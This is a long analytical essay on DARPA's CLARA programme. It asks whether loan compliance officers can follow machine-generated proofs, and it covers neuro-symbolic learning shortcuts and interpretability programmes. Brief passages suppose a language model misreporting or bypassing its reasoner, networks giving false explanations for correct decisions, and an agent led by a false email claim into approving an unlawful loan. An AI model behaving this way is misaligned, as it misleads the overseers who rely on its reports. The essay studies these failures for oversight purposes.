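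Grosof illustrates the problem with probabilities. To assign a probability to every possible combination of 600 true-or-false statements, a system would need about 2^600 numbers, more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2^10 = 61,440. This saving depends on the groups being independent. If two borrowers share an owner and the system treats their defaults as unrelated, it can use that false assumption to prove that the risk is low. The explanation should state the independence assumption, preferably near the top.

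One applicant objected that the structure of the probabilities is often unknown or changes over time. DARPA replied that the structure doesn't have to be known in advance, and that it expects learning the structure to be one of the programme's challenges.

A polynomial limit also does little to keep proofs short enough for people to read. With 1,000 rules, a method whose work grows with the square of the number of rules may take a million steps. An officer can't read that many, although a computer can easily run them. A system that meets the limit on computing time may therefore still rely heavily on hierarchy.

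### Reading a rule and changing it

Suppose the officer opens line 4 and finds that the system lacks the exemption for government securities. CLARA systems are supposed to let users add or change knowledge through rules as well as training examples, so the bank could add the exemption directly as a rule and see the conclusion change. With an ordinary neural network, it might have to collect examples of exempt loans and retrain the network.

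Editing would improve oversight because overseers could use the explanation to correct the system. It could also help a team meet the Phase 2 condition on training data, because a rule can replace many examples. But the metrics set no target for editing, such as how long a correction takes or how often it breaks something else. For instance, a change to the rule for calculating totals would affect every loan in the bank.

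CODORD gives a reason to doubt that an officer could make the change herself. In 2024, Grosof said that subject-matter experts can't write directly in logic and depend on knowledge engineers, who have years of training. He estimated that a debugged statement costs between $100 and $10,000 and takes days to months. An expert who can read a rule in English may still be unable to write it in logic. Unless CODORD or something like it succeeds, "editable by experts in the field" will often mean that the expert has to ask an engineer to make the change.

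In some cases, nobody will have written the rule. An applicant asked whether teams could assume that rules, such as those from financial regulations, would be given in advance. DARPA said no and confirmed that learning rules from data is within the programme's scope.

### The Regulation W pilot

DARPA's main practical example is the 2015 pilot on Regulation W. A user enters a question about a transaction, and the system returns an answer with a proof as its explanation. Grosof says the system provided an audit trail and, to an order of magnitude, was 1,000 times faster and a million times cheaper than the existing, essentially manual method, with a false-alarm rate 100 times lower.

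As expected, a computer can apply written rules faster and more cheaply than a person. The cost figure covers each additional case but not the cost of writing the rules. As an invented example, suppose a bank needs 500 rules at $1,000 each, and a manual check costs $100. The rules cost $500,000, so the system pays for itself only after about 5,000 checks. That could be worthwhile for a large bank but not for a small one. In 2024, Grosof described the pilot as still the state of the art because there had been so little progress on writing rules.

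The false-alarm figure is more interesting for oversight, because officers who see many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. But a system can reduce false alarms by raising fewer alarms overall, and the slides don't report how many violations the system missed. The CODORD slides omit the false-alarm figure, though they otherwise make the same claims about the pilot. Grosof was the lead author of the pilot paper, so an independent evaluation would carry more weight.

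The figures for speed, cost and false alarms would be the same if no compliance officer had ever opened a proof, so they don't show whether officers could follow the proofs. Officers may well have been able to, and Grosof says that even people who are not experts in logic can understand rule-based explanations.

### Will anyone test the readers?

In its answer about ethics-board submissions, DARPA did not say whether a proof alone is enough to show strong explainability. It also did not say whether the IV&V team will test the proofs on readers.

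The IV&V team would have opportunities to do so. One group of performers will build a library that connects the other teams' software, and Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that it will include "end-to-end explainability tools". The IV&V team writes the scoring rubric for the library and could include a test with subject-matter experts. It also sets the scenarios for the two hackathons. Grosof expects the hackathons to encourage clearer and more explainable tools because teams will have to work with one another's software. But the people at a hackathon are mostly AI researchers, and a compliance officer may not be able to follow a proof that they can.

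DARPA aimed to make the awards by 16 June 2026, but as of early October neither the winning teams nor any results seem to be public. The programme would be less than four months old, so results would be surprising this soon.

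## Can people who are not logicians follow such proofs?

Gentzen modelled natural deduction on the way mathematicians argue, and DARPA is relying on compliance officers to find this style of reasoning natural as well. Psychologists have argued for decades about how people without training in logic make deductions. Much of the argument is about whether the mind uses rules like Gentzen's.

### Two theories of deduction

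The psychologist Lance Rips argued in *The Psychology of Proof* (1994) that everybody has an innate set of deduction rules resembling natural deduction, and he wrote a program called PSYCOP that applies them. If he is right, a proof in this style is close to something the reader could have thought of herself. One point in his favour is that people everywhere reason from suppositions ("suppose the borrower defaults") to see what would follow, which is also how natural deduction works.

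Rips tested the theory by fitting PSYCOP to people's answers on reasoning problems. He estimated how often each rule was available to people, given which rules each problem needed. According to *A Logical Design for the Mind?*, Cosmides and Tooby's (1996) review of the book, the fitted model explained fairly well which problems people found hard. But the estimates varied enormously. Some rules seemed always available, while one called OR introduction was unavailable more than 80% of the time.

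OR introduction is the step from "A" to "A or B". Rips's main opponent, Philip Johnson-Laird, agrees that people balk at it, and suggests in *Deductive Reasoning* (1999) that this is because the conclusion is less informative than the premise. Formal proofs often need the step, though. Suppose an exemption covers any loan backed by "cash or government securities", and a loan is backed by cash. A strict proof first concludes that the loan is backed by cash or government securities, and a banker may well wonder why securities are mentioned. Whoever writes the rules can avoid this by writing separate exemptions for cash and for government securities.

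Cosmides and Tooby found it odd that a mind would contain rules it so often can't use. They also pointed out that the chance of failure grows with each step. To take an invented figure, someone with an 80% chance of getting each step right has a 51% chance of getting three in a row right and an 11% chance of getting ten.

Johnson-Laird thinks people mostly don't reason with formal rules. On his theory, they build mental models, which represent the situations that the premises allow, and accept a conclusion if it holds in all of them. One experiment he relies on is about the positions of five objects. People learn two facts about a row, that A is to the left of B and that B is to the left of C. They also learn that D stands in front of A while E stands in front of C, and they have to work out where D is in relation to E. Someone using formal rules would first have to derive that A is left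 of C. In another version, E is in front of B, so the proof doesn't need that step. If people use rules, the second version should be easier, but *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) reports no reliable difference. Each of these descriptions fits only one layout, and the task became much harder when a description fitted two.

The dispute is still open, and most of this evidence comes from people with a theory to defend. Cosmides and Tooby thought Rips had shown that some mental rules probably exist, and they agreed with him that the mental-models theory was too vague about how to derive its predictions. They proposed a third theory, in which people have some logical rules alongside specialised procedures for particular kinds of content.

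The two theories give different advice to somebody designing a proof for a banker. Rips's theory favours short chains of steps that use only the readily available rules. Johnson-Laird's favours keeping down the number of possibilities the reader has to hold in mind, and he says that more than three causes trouble. It is easy to exceed three. Take these two statements:

- The loan has cash backing or a guarantee, or both.
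- The loan has a guarantee or an exemption, or both.

Together the statements leave five possibilities. If each statement included "but not both", there would be only two. On problems of this kind, Princeton students drew the right conclusion about 75% of the time with two possibilities and less than 30% with five. For the general public, the figures were just over 20% and less than 5%.

### Following a proof is easier than finding one

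These experiments mostly asked people to work out what follows, whereas the reader of a proof has somebody else's working in front of her. The difference can be large, as another of Johnson-Laird's problems illustrates. Exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- It contains a king or an ace, or both.
- It contains a queen or an ace, or both.
- It contains a jack or a ten, or both.

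Could the hand contain an ace? In one experiment, 95% of participants said yes, which is wrong. A short proof shows why:

1. Suppose the hand contains an ace.
2. Then the statement about the king or ace is true.
3. The statement about the queen or ace is also true.
4. Only one statement is true, so the hand can't contain an ace.

This is natural deduction, including a supposition that is rejected in the last line. Almost nobody solves the puzzle, but most readers can probably follow the proof. That is encouraging for DARPA, because overseers most need a proof when they are confident and wrong. The evidence is limited, though, because the participants saw only the puzzle, and nobody knows how many would have changed their minds after seeing the proof. Johnson-Laird says people's confidence in such illusions makes the correct analysis hard to explain, although he thinks this one is easy to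 understand in retrospect.

### What happened when people read proofs

Several experiments on the kind of proof that software produces come from research on ontologies, which are sets of formal statements defining the terms of a field. An error in one definition can have absurd consequences elsewhere. One medical ontology, for example, implied that amputating a finger was also amputating the whole hand. The people who maintain the ontology then need to know why that conclusion follows.

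Software can explain a conclusion with a justification, which is a minimal set of statements from which the conclusion follows, or with a proof, which adds the steps in between. Researchers turned to justifications because they often seemed to be enough. Matthew Horridge and colleagues then ran experiments on what makes a justification hard to understand, and Tu Anh Nguyen and colleagues drew on about 500 ontologies to look for inference rules that people could understand. Nguyen's team also built a model to predict how understandable a proof of a few steps would be. Such a model could help DARPA assess every proof automatically, without recruiting readers each time.

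Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gave proofs to 16 students with some training in logic, after a ten-minute refresher video. The conclusion of one proof was that there are no cell cultures. Every cell culture is a material object, and every material object contains an atom. A cell culture contains only cells, so the atom must be a cell. But every cell is a compound, and nothing is both an atom and a compound.

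Each student saw four proofs on different topics: a short text, a long text, a short tree and a long tree. A tree links each conclusion to the statements it follows from. The team shortened proofs by merging some steps and leaving out trivial ones, such as "every object that is both an atom and a cell is an atom". Students rated the short proofs easier, whether they were texts or trees. Fifteen of the 16 students ranked the long text third or fourth for comprehensibility.

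That study measured how hard the proofs felt. In later experiments, described in *In the Head of the Beholder*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues added questions with right and wrong answers, such as which statement could replace a step in the proof. They recruited participants online without requiring any background in logic, and replaced the medical terms with nonsense words or letters so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

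| Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 students | Short or long, text or tree | Short proofs felt easier |
| 173 people online | Text or tree, static or interactive | Average score 2.36 out of 12, with no detectable difference between formats |
| 108 people online | Text or tree, with simpler proofs | Average score 2.30 out of 6, with no advantage found for either format |

The scores are poor. In the larger study, even the participants who did better on a short test of general reasoning ability averaged only 2.87 out of 12. About 61% of the participants had never worked with propositional logic, the simplest kind. People ranked trees above text but didn't answer more accurately with them. A team that tested its proofs only with a satisfaction questionnaire could easily pick a format that readers prefer but don't understand any better than the alternatives.

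These results don't establish that ordinary people can't read proofs. One of the statements was "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", which would slow any reader down. Some participants reported being overloaded, and several finished suspiciously fast, possibly because they were paid a flat fee. Scores were also so low that a real difference between formats would be hard to detect.

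None of these experiments tested a specialist reading about her own field. That is the case DARPA cares about, and Alrabbaa and colleagues name it as a direction for future work. A compliance officer has more motivation than an online participant and knows what collateral is. I expect she would do considerably better than 20%, but the experiments don't show whether she would do well enough to catch a mistake.

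### What makes a proof hard

Long proofs are hard to follow, but cutting steps helps only up to a point. A justification is in effect a one-step proof, and Alrabbaa and colleagues note that each of its statements can look reasonable even when their combined effect is unclear.

Some steps are hard because logic uses ordinary words in unfamiliar ways. Suppose a system establishes that all the collateral for a loan is government securities. In logic, that is true even if the loan has no collateral, so it doesn't follow that anything backs the loan. Many of Borgwardt's students struggled with formal steps that combined "only" with "at least one". They did much better when they read the step as text or saw it a second time, so a little training might help a lot.

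Negation makes a familiar rule harder to apply. Given the rule "if the loan is lawful, the total is within the limit", most people can go from "the loan is lawful" to "the total is within the limit". It is harder to go from "the total is not within the limit" to "the loan is not lawful". Johnson-Laird explains that rule theorists such as Rips treat this second inference as a chain of steps in which the reasoner supposes the loan is lawful, derives a contradiction, and rejects the supposition. Software can spare the reader those steps if somebody has written the rule as "if the total is over the limit, the loan is unlawful".

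People who are not logicians should find exceptions fairly natural. According to *Reasoning about possibilities* (2024), experiments have confirmed that people withdraw an inference when they know something to the contrary, as defeasible rules do. Nested exceptions are harder to follow because the reader has to work out which one takes precedence, and each new layer can reverse the answer. For example, securities might exempt a loan unless the borrower has already pledged them elsewhere, but the exemption might still apply if the other lender has released them. Alrabbaa and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation of ways to display proofs with defeasible rules, but its participants were postgraduate students.

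Background knowledge can help or mislead. Some of Borgwardt's students focused on a premise they thought was false, such as "every artist is a professional", and lost interest in the proof. This spoiled the experiment, but a bank would want a loan officer to react this way to a false premise about a loan.

An expert may accept a bad step because she believes the conclusion. In an experiment that Johnson-Laird describes, people read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and that some of the gourmets were wine drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen were wine drinkers, which doesn't follow. When the second premise was instead that some of the gourmets were Italians, very few concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians, although the logic was identical. An officer may likewise read a proof less carefully when she expects the result than when it surprises her.

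### What a limit on unfolding can repair

If CLARA's limit of ten applies to each line, it helps readers navigate the proof but does little else. One of Borgwardt's students liked trees because they were easy to navigate, since the student could finish one branch, forget it, and still know where to find it later.

The interactive tree in the study of 173 people is fairly similar to what CLARA requires. At first it showed only the conclusion, and participants could unfold each step to see the statements behind it, or hide them again. Participants ranked the tree above both kinds of text, but it did not detectably improve their scores. This result does not support unfolding, but it is only weak evidence against it because the questions were so hard.

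The limit is set in lines, but the number of lines is a poor guide to difficulty. The two statements about cash backing and guarantees take up two lines and leave five possibilities, while ten lines of arithmetic about one loan leave only one. Folding can also separate two premises into different branches when the mistake lies in how they interact, so an officer who opens each branch separately may find nothing wrong with either. Nor does folding explain an unfamiliar rule or supply a missing reason.

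A simpler option is to show the overseer only the premises, known as a justification. Alrabbaa and colleagues expected a larger difference between proofs and justifications than between text and tree versions of a proof, but they did not test it. DARPA's independent testers could do so with compliance officers. If officers caught as many errors from the premises as from a full proof, the proof would still be useful for automatic checking, but it would be hard to defend as the better explanation.

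### Putting the proof into English

Programs usually translate proofs into English with templates. They use a fixed English pattern for each kind of statement and join the statements with phrases such as "from the facts that... it follows that". The wording of individual statements seems to matter. Alrabbaa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people understood a controlled form of English significantly better than a notation that put keywords such as "SubTypeOf" into the formulas. In another experiment, that notation was no more effective than the formal symbols, so adding a few English keywords is apparently not enough.

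Templates are predictable but produce dull, repetitive text. Most of Borgwardt's students disliked the long version, although one said the redundancy helped to connect the pieces. The natural compromise is a tree with an English sentence at each step, so the layout shows the structure and the reader doesn't need the notation. Alrabbaa's online participants had trees of this kind and still did badly, so readable sentences don't guarantee that people will understand how the steps fit together.

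A language model can write much better prose than a template because it can merge dull steps, choose sensible headings and use a banker's vocabulary. In its CODORD solicitation, DARPA credits these models with "outstanding strengths" in processing language but calls them "fundamentally limited" in how much assurance their reasoning can reach. It mentions generating English from logic only as a possible source of training data. A CLARA team that used a model to present its proofs would therefore make the reader rely on the less trustworthy component to understand them.

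These errors can be hard to notice. For example, the statement that all the collateral for a loan is government securities is true even if there is no collateral. A model might render it as "the loan is backed by government securities", which reads better but is false if there is no collateral. The officer would then think the loan qualified for an exemption. Or the system might have found no record of cash backing, and the model might write that the loan has no cash backing. The records might simply be incomplete, but the officer would no longer have a reason to check. In both cases the formal proof could be valid, and software that checked it would report no problem.

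In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model could translate formal mathematical statements into English more or less correctly about three-quarters of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so the error rate is probably much lower now. Rarer errors are still a problem for an overseer, because she has less reason to expect them and can't read the formal version to check.

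One safeguard is to translate the English back into logic and have software compare the result with the original proof. This should catch a dropped condition, but it could miss the collateral mistake if the second translation made the opposite error and restored the original formula. A more conservative design would keep fixed templates for the facts and rules and let the model only write the headings and choose the order of presentation.

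A team could also test the translation by asking officers whether a changed fact, such as missing collateral, would change the conclusion. The team would then compare their answers with the reasoning system's. A wrong answer would mean the explanation had failed, and an engineer would have to find out whether the translation was bad or the officer was confused.

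## What does a proof leave unexplained when part of the system is learned?

So far the loan proof has started from figures in the bank's records, but some facts it needs may exist only in documents. Whether a borrower is an affiliate depends on who controls it, and whether a deal counts as a loan can depend on the wording of a contract. A bank with thousands of files might use a neural network to read them. Every proof would then depend on the network's readings but would not explain how the network arrived at them.

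### Training a network through rules

Grosof's main example of how to join logic and learning is DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues introduced in *DeepProbLog* (2018). It extends ProbLog, in which a person enters a probability for each basic fact and the software calculates the probability of whatever the rules derive from those facts. DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply the probabilities of the basic facts.

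The standard demonstration is adding handwritten digits. The program contains the rule for addition, and the network looks at each image and gives a probability to every digit from 0 to 9. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes training the network on pairs of images labelled only with their sum, not with the individual digits. If the sum is 8, the system adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that make 8, then adjusts the network to increase that total. To work out the adjustment, it converts the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications and calculates how a small change in each of the network's outputs would affect that total.

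In the loan case, assume the amount is over the limit, so the bank must refuse if the borrower is an affiliate and the deal is a loan. The network assigns these two conditions probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95. If they are independent, the probability that the rule forbids the deal is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

If the correct decision in this training file was in fact to approve, the system gave that outcome a probability of only 0.145, made up of three cases:

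- The deal is a loan but the borrower is not an affiliate: 0.095
- The borrower is an affiliate but the deal is not a loan: 0.045
- Neither is true: 0.005

Training will lower both readings, the ownership reading more so because the network gave it lower confidence. The mistake may have been about the contract, but that can't be identified from the decision alone.

### Where the proof stops

The officer would see something like this:

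1. The borrower is an affiliate (0.90, from the ownership filing).
2. The deal is a loan (0.95, from the contract).
3. The total would be over the limit (loan records).
4. So the bank may not make the loan (0.855).

She can check line 4 with a calculator, but the proof doesn't break line 1 down any further. The network may have relied on a sentence naming the parent company, or on a letterhead that often appears in affiliates' files, and the proof would be identical in both cases. CLARA calls for fine-grained proofs, but the most detailed step here is a single number from a network, and explaining that number requires methods that examine the network itself.

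A link to the relevant page would let the officer read the filing and check whether the network was right. That may be enough for one loan, but not for deciding whether the bank should rely on the network for the next thousand loans.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A system that learns this way can reach the right decisions while misidentifying what is in front of it. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops every time it should, but its explanation is false. If someone then reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

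The loan rule has the same weakness. Two yes-or-no facts can combine in four ways, and only one combination (an affiliate and a loan) requires a refusal, so the network has to identify that one correctly. The other three all lead to approval, so for each of them the network can output any of the three without changing the decision. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reading the files that always produce the right decision, and 26 of them get at least one combination wrong.

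In all 26, the explanations for refusals are correct, so an officer who reviewed only refused loans would never find the problem. The mistakes are in the explanations for approvals, where the explanation might be that a deal isn't a loan when the real reason is that the borrower isn't an affiliate. These mistakes would become apparent if, for example, the bank used the same network to list its affiliates.

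Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of counting in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and also tested how often shortcuts occur. They trained DeepProbLog and two other systems on two simple tasks and kept 30 models of each type that had learned the task almost perfectly. The training data covered every possible combination of concepts, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. When the task was to tell whether three binary digits add up to an odd number, every model learned a shortcut. On digit addition, 83% to 100% did, depending on the system.

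Changing each system's architecture to handle each concept separately did help, reducing the share of models with shortcuts to zero on both tasks. The bank could similarly have one network read only ownership filings and another read only contracts. This would rule out all 26 shortcuts, provided the training files included all four combinations. If the bank had no files on affiliates' deals that were not loans, the contract network could output "loan" every time without causing a wrong decision.

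The researchers found that this remedy can fail when the data has gaps. In one test, they trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. In another, they used real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The F1 scores below are out of 100 and penalise both false alarms and misses.

| Task and system | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Digit sums, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
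| Digit sums, DeepProbLog with three remedies | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

DeepProbLog got most of the digit sums right but identified almost none of the digits. None of the three remedies raised its concept score when used alone: labelling some of the concepts, making the system reconstruct the image from its concepts, and encouraging it to use the full range of concepts.

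The driving result is closer to what an overseer would face, but it is harder to interpret. A score of 71.4 leaves many ordinary errors, so shortcuts can't account for all the wrong concepts. Some of the concept labels were also wrong, especially for left turns. The systems date from 2023 or earlier, and a current vision model would presumably recognise pedestrians much better, but the rule would still be ambiguous. If a network is trained only on whether the car should stop, nothing in its training requires it to distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

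The problem can also occur in systems other than DeepProbLog. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), it can occur whenever the rules let the wrong concepts lead to the correct answer and training doesn't measure the quality of the concepts.

### Fixing the concepts

The most direct remedy is to have people label the concepts, but this is expensive, and ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination of them. A large pretrained model could label them more cheaply but would make mistakes of its own. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes, which need only a few labelled examples of each concept. The network classifies new cases by their similarity to those examples.

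Another remedy is to train on a second task that needs the same concepts. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a few pairs of digits. Its concept score was 0.0 when it learned only to add them, 37.6 when it learned only to multiply them, and 99.8 when it learned to do both. The bank could train its network to predict both which loans to refuse and which borrowers appear in its affiliate reports.

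Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. The method in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) searches exhaustively for wrong mappings that satisfy the rules, then adds constraints to eliminate them. This would suit a bank that can write down its rules, but someone has to check that the added constraints are true.

None of these remedies is reliable yet on realistic data. Marconato and colleagues list ten strategies in their overview. Researchers had tried four of them on the driving data, including concept labels and prototypes, and none of the four prevented every shortcut.

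If labels are scarce, a team can train several networks and compare them. If the networks make the same decisions but assign different concepts to the same input, at least some of them must have the concepts wrong. Matching concepts are weaker evidence that the concepts are right, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The first stage of a concept bottleneck model predicts labelled concepts from the input, and the second makes the decision from those predictions alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020 and tested the design on tasks such as grading arthritis in knee X-rays. A doctor who disagrees with a predicted concept can correct it and see whether the grade changes. Grosof lists concept bottlenecks among the opportunities for CLARA teams.

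Their typical weakness is information leakage. A concept prediction is usually a number, which can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. For example, the bank's network might score affiliates in shipping at 0.97 and other affiliates at 0.93. The second stage could then learn to treat shipping companies differently, while the officer would see "affiliate: yes" in every case.

In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network to recognise 4s and 5s, then used only those two outputs to predict whether other digits were odd or even. The predictions were clearly better than chance, although the outputs should have been useless for this task. The network had learned the two concepts without being trained on the odd-or-even task, so training the stages separately does not fully prevent leakage.

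Rounding each concept to yes or no removes most of the hidden information, but it also removes the uncertainty. The officer would no longer know that the network's probability for an affiliate was 0.90 rather than 0.999. A fixed rule is a better safeguard, because a rule that only multiplies two probabilities can't be trained to treat 0.97 as a code for shipping.

A bottleneck can also include concepts that have no names. In the driving experiment, Marconato and colleagues found that a bottleneck model scored 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on concepts, higher on both than DeepProbLog with concept labels. But the model also used extra features it had learned without labels, so an explanation that listed only the 21 named concepts would leave out part of the basis for its decision.

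### Built in or tacked on

Language models are usually given access to logic by letting them call a reasoner as an outside tool. The model reads the loan file, sends the relevant facts to the reasoner, and passes on the answer. DARPA describes this as reasoning "tacked onto" machine learning. It wants reasoning "in the guts" of the learning system, so that both training and inference are based on it. Language models are still eligible for CLARA, since DARPA counts them as a kind of neural network.

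Grosof calls tacking on "insufficient" but gives little argument for this in his slides. One good reason is that the language model can bypass the reasoner. It might send no request, leave out a fact, or misreport the answer. In DeepProbLog, every answer goes through the rules, and an answer that contradicts them gets a probability of zero. DeepProbLog also carries uncertainty through to the conclusion, whereas a language model may pass the reasoner the fact that the borrower is an affiliate without the 0.90.

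There is also a good case for tacking a language model onto a separate reasoner. Shortcuts arise because DeepProbLog learns concepts from final decisions. A language model that learned the word "affiliate" from ordinary text, and that nobody has since trained on the bank's decisions, has not been rewarded for changing the word's meaning to fit them. It will sometimes misread a filing, but those mistakes should be easier to find because they will often produce wrong decisions. The officer can also compare the request with the file, and the bank can replace the model without changing the reasoner. The computation is simpler too, since the number of combinations DeepProbLog has to consider can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain facts.

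Ordinary software can address some of the objections to tacking a reasoner onto a model. It can require the model to send the reasoner a request for every loan, and it can show the officer the reply unedited. For a bank with clearly written documents, that may be the better design. The argument for building reasoning in is stronger for a system such as a drone, which has to combine many uncertain sensor readings. In both designs, the proof covers only what happens after the network has interpreted the documents or sensor readings.

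It isn't clear who in CLARA will check that a network's concepts match their names. An applicant asked whether the learning systems were supposed to produce outputs already tied to the logic's symbols. DARPA replied that the techniques the teams develop could address this "grounding", which permits the work but doesn't require it. CLARA's limit on error rates may not catch a shortcut, because a shortcut can leave the error rate unchanged. Its reliability test might catch one, because it includes edge cases.

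Even more shortcuts are possible when a CLARA system also has to learn its rules from data. With the loan rule fixed, the system can misread the facts in 26 ways without making a wrong decision. If it can also change the rule, it can use "affiliate" to mean almost anything and adjust the rule to match. Marconato and colleagues expected systems that learn both concepts and rules to have shortcuts, but left that question for later work.

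### What calibration would have to show

The applicant who asked DARPA about assurance with probabilities pointed out that any guarantee depends on the learning system's probabilities being well calibrated. A calibrated network is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.90. In its reply, DARPA suggested giving a distribution over possible probabilities, or describing how approximate they are, instead of bounds, but it didn't mention calibration.

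Bounds would show the officer the uncertainty more accurately. If testing showed only that the ownership reading was right with probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and the contract reading with probability between 0.90 and 0.98, the probability that both are right could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95. This range doesn't assume independence, which would be doubtful if both readings came from the same poor scan. Assuming independence hardly matters when the exact probabilities are 0.90 and 0.95, since the answer must lie between 0.85 and 0.90, but it matters a lot when both are 0.60, because the answer could be anything from 0.20 to 0.60.

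But the bounds are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. To test the ownership reading, the bank would need to take files that the network scored at about 0.90, have people establish who controls each borrower, and count how often the network was right. If it was right on 90 of 100 files, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. If it was right on 900 of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 88% to 92%.

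A good average can hide poor accuracy on one kind of document. If 80% of the filings are typed and the network reads 98% of those correctly, it could read only 58% of the handwritten ones correctly and still be right 90% of the time overall. An officer who relied on the 90% figure for a handwritten filing would be far too confident. The bank would therefore need to test calibration separately for each kind of document, and again whenever the documents changed.

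It would also have to test each learned premise, not just the final decision. The car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights could be perfectly calibrated about when to stop, but its stated reason would be wrong whenever it mistook a pedestrian for a red light. Testing the premises requires people to label the concepts. The same labels would help detect shortcuts, so the bank could use one sample for both tests.

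### ANSR and the limits of assurance

DARPA had already funded work on assurance for partly learned systems. Its call for that programme, the Information Innovation Office's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), planned three phases over 48 months, from January 2023 to January 2027. The test case is an autonomous drone that surveys a crowded city and reports who and what is there.

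ANSR requires teams to identify "assured regions", where they can establish that the system meets its specification, and "regions of no-assurance", where they have to estimate the risk instead. This distinction could be more useful to an overseer than a probability alone. A loan officer who learned that nobody had validated the network on handwritten filings would know to read a handwritten filing herself, even if the network's output was a probability of 0.99.

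A separate adversarial team changes the scenes, for instance by altering the types of people and vehicles or how they move. The target is a performance drop of less than 5%. These changes can expose shortcuts by breaking up the combinations that hide them, but only if the new scenes require the system to treat the confused concepts differently. An emergency in which the faulty car is allowed to cross a red light would expose the fault, but adding more pedestrians and red lights would not.

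ANSR also measures how accurately systems classify objects and recognise activities, so it scores some of the learned concepts directly. The metrics Grosof presented for CLARA include no such score.

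## How do other public programmes define a good explanation?

A CLARA proof goes back only as far as the numbers that a network supplies. AI Forge, which DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in June 2026, addresses how a network produces those numbers. It pays universities to find out what causes a model's behaviour, with the aim of producing causal claims that an operator can test.

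The programme began as one item in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. In it, the White House called on DARPA to lead a programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Control means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend, and adversarial robustness means keeping them working under deliberate attack.

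A workshop in January 2026 turned the item into research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for teams applying to the first cycle, lists the participants as eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government stakeholders. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, describes the result as a consensus roadmap in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026). Neither document mentions operators among the participants, although they are the ones who would have to act on an explanation during a mission.

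### What "operational interpretability" means

AI Forge defines interpretability as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans. This definition covers more than the study of a model's workings and includes much of what DARPA called explainability in its XAI programme.

DARPA seeks "operational interpretability", which it contrasts with explanations in routine settings. Methods should work at scale, suit the user's role, and cover both a model's internal mechanisms and the outward behaviour of black boxes. They should also help people understand the model's uncertainty and anticipate its failures.

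For the bank's compliance officer, a routine explanation would give the reason the network refused one loan. From an operational explanation, she might learn that the network tends to refuse lawful loans to shipping companies, so she should check those herself. This kind is harder to produce, but she can use it before the network makes its next mistake.

DARPA wants to measure these methods with rigorous benchmarks relevant to the mission. A benchmark could test the method alone, by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the tool finds it, or it could test people, by checking whether officers with the tool catch more faults than officers without it. DARPA doesn't say which kind it expects. Testing people better fits its stated aim of effective human oversight, but testing the method alone is cheaper.

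### Causal claims that predict behaviour

DARPA complains that many interpretability methods offer only correlations, such as "this feature mattered". It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how those mechanisms will behave under stress, and how the model's logic shifts during operation.

Suppose a researcher finds that one component of the loan network is active in most refusals and responds to shipping companies. This is a correlation, since the component might have no effect on the decision and something else in those files might be causing the refusals. To support a causal claim, the researcher could switch the component off and see whether refusals become approvals. She could also change the affiliate's business in the file from shipping to farming and leave everything else the same.

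The claim should then predict new cases, and the evaluator has to choose revealing ones, as in XAI's prediction tasks. Lawful loans to shipping companies would be a good test because the bank's rule predicts approval and the researcher's claim predicts refusal. If the network refused 36 of 40 such loans, the claim would have strong support.

Even then, the claim would hold only for conditions like those in the test. The network might rely on different features when it reads a poor scan, and a language model's behaviour can change as text builds up in a long session. An evaluator would have to repeat the test under the conditions in which the bank uses the system. DARPA also wants *operators* to predict, explain and audit the model's behaviour, so it isn't enough for a researcher to be able to predict the network's behaviour from a diagram of its components.

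DARPA also mentions that researchers could apply the same tools to models trained on scientific data and perhaps extract concepts new to science. The explanation would then be for a scientist trying to learn from the model, who may not need to supervise it.

### Failures that build up over many steps

DARPA wants methods that find the root cause of failures that begin long before anyone notices them. It wants these methods to work without access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model from a company usually don't have.

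In a hypothetical case, the bank uses an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions on its own, to handle loans to affiliates. At step 60, the agent reads an incorrect claim in an email that the bank has sold one of its affiliates, and copies the claim into its notes. At step 390, it approves an unlawful loan to that company. The approval looks reasonable to anyone who reads only the last few steps.

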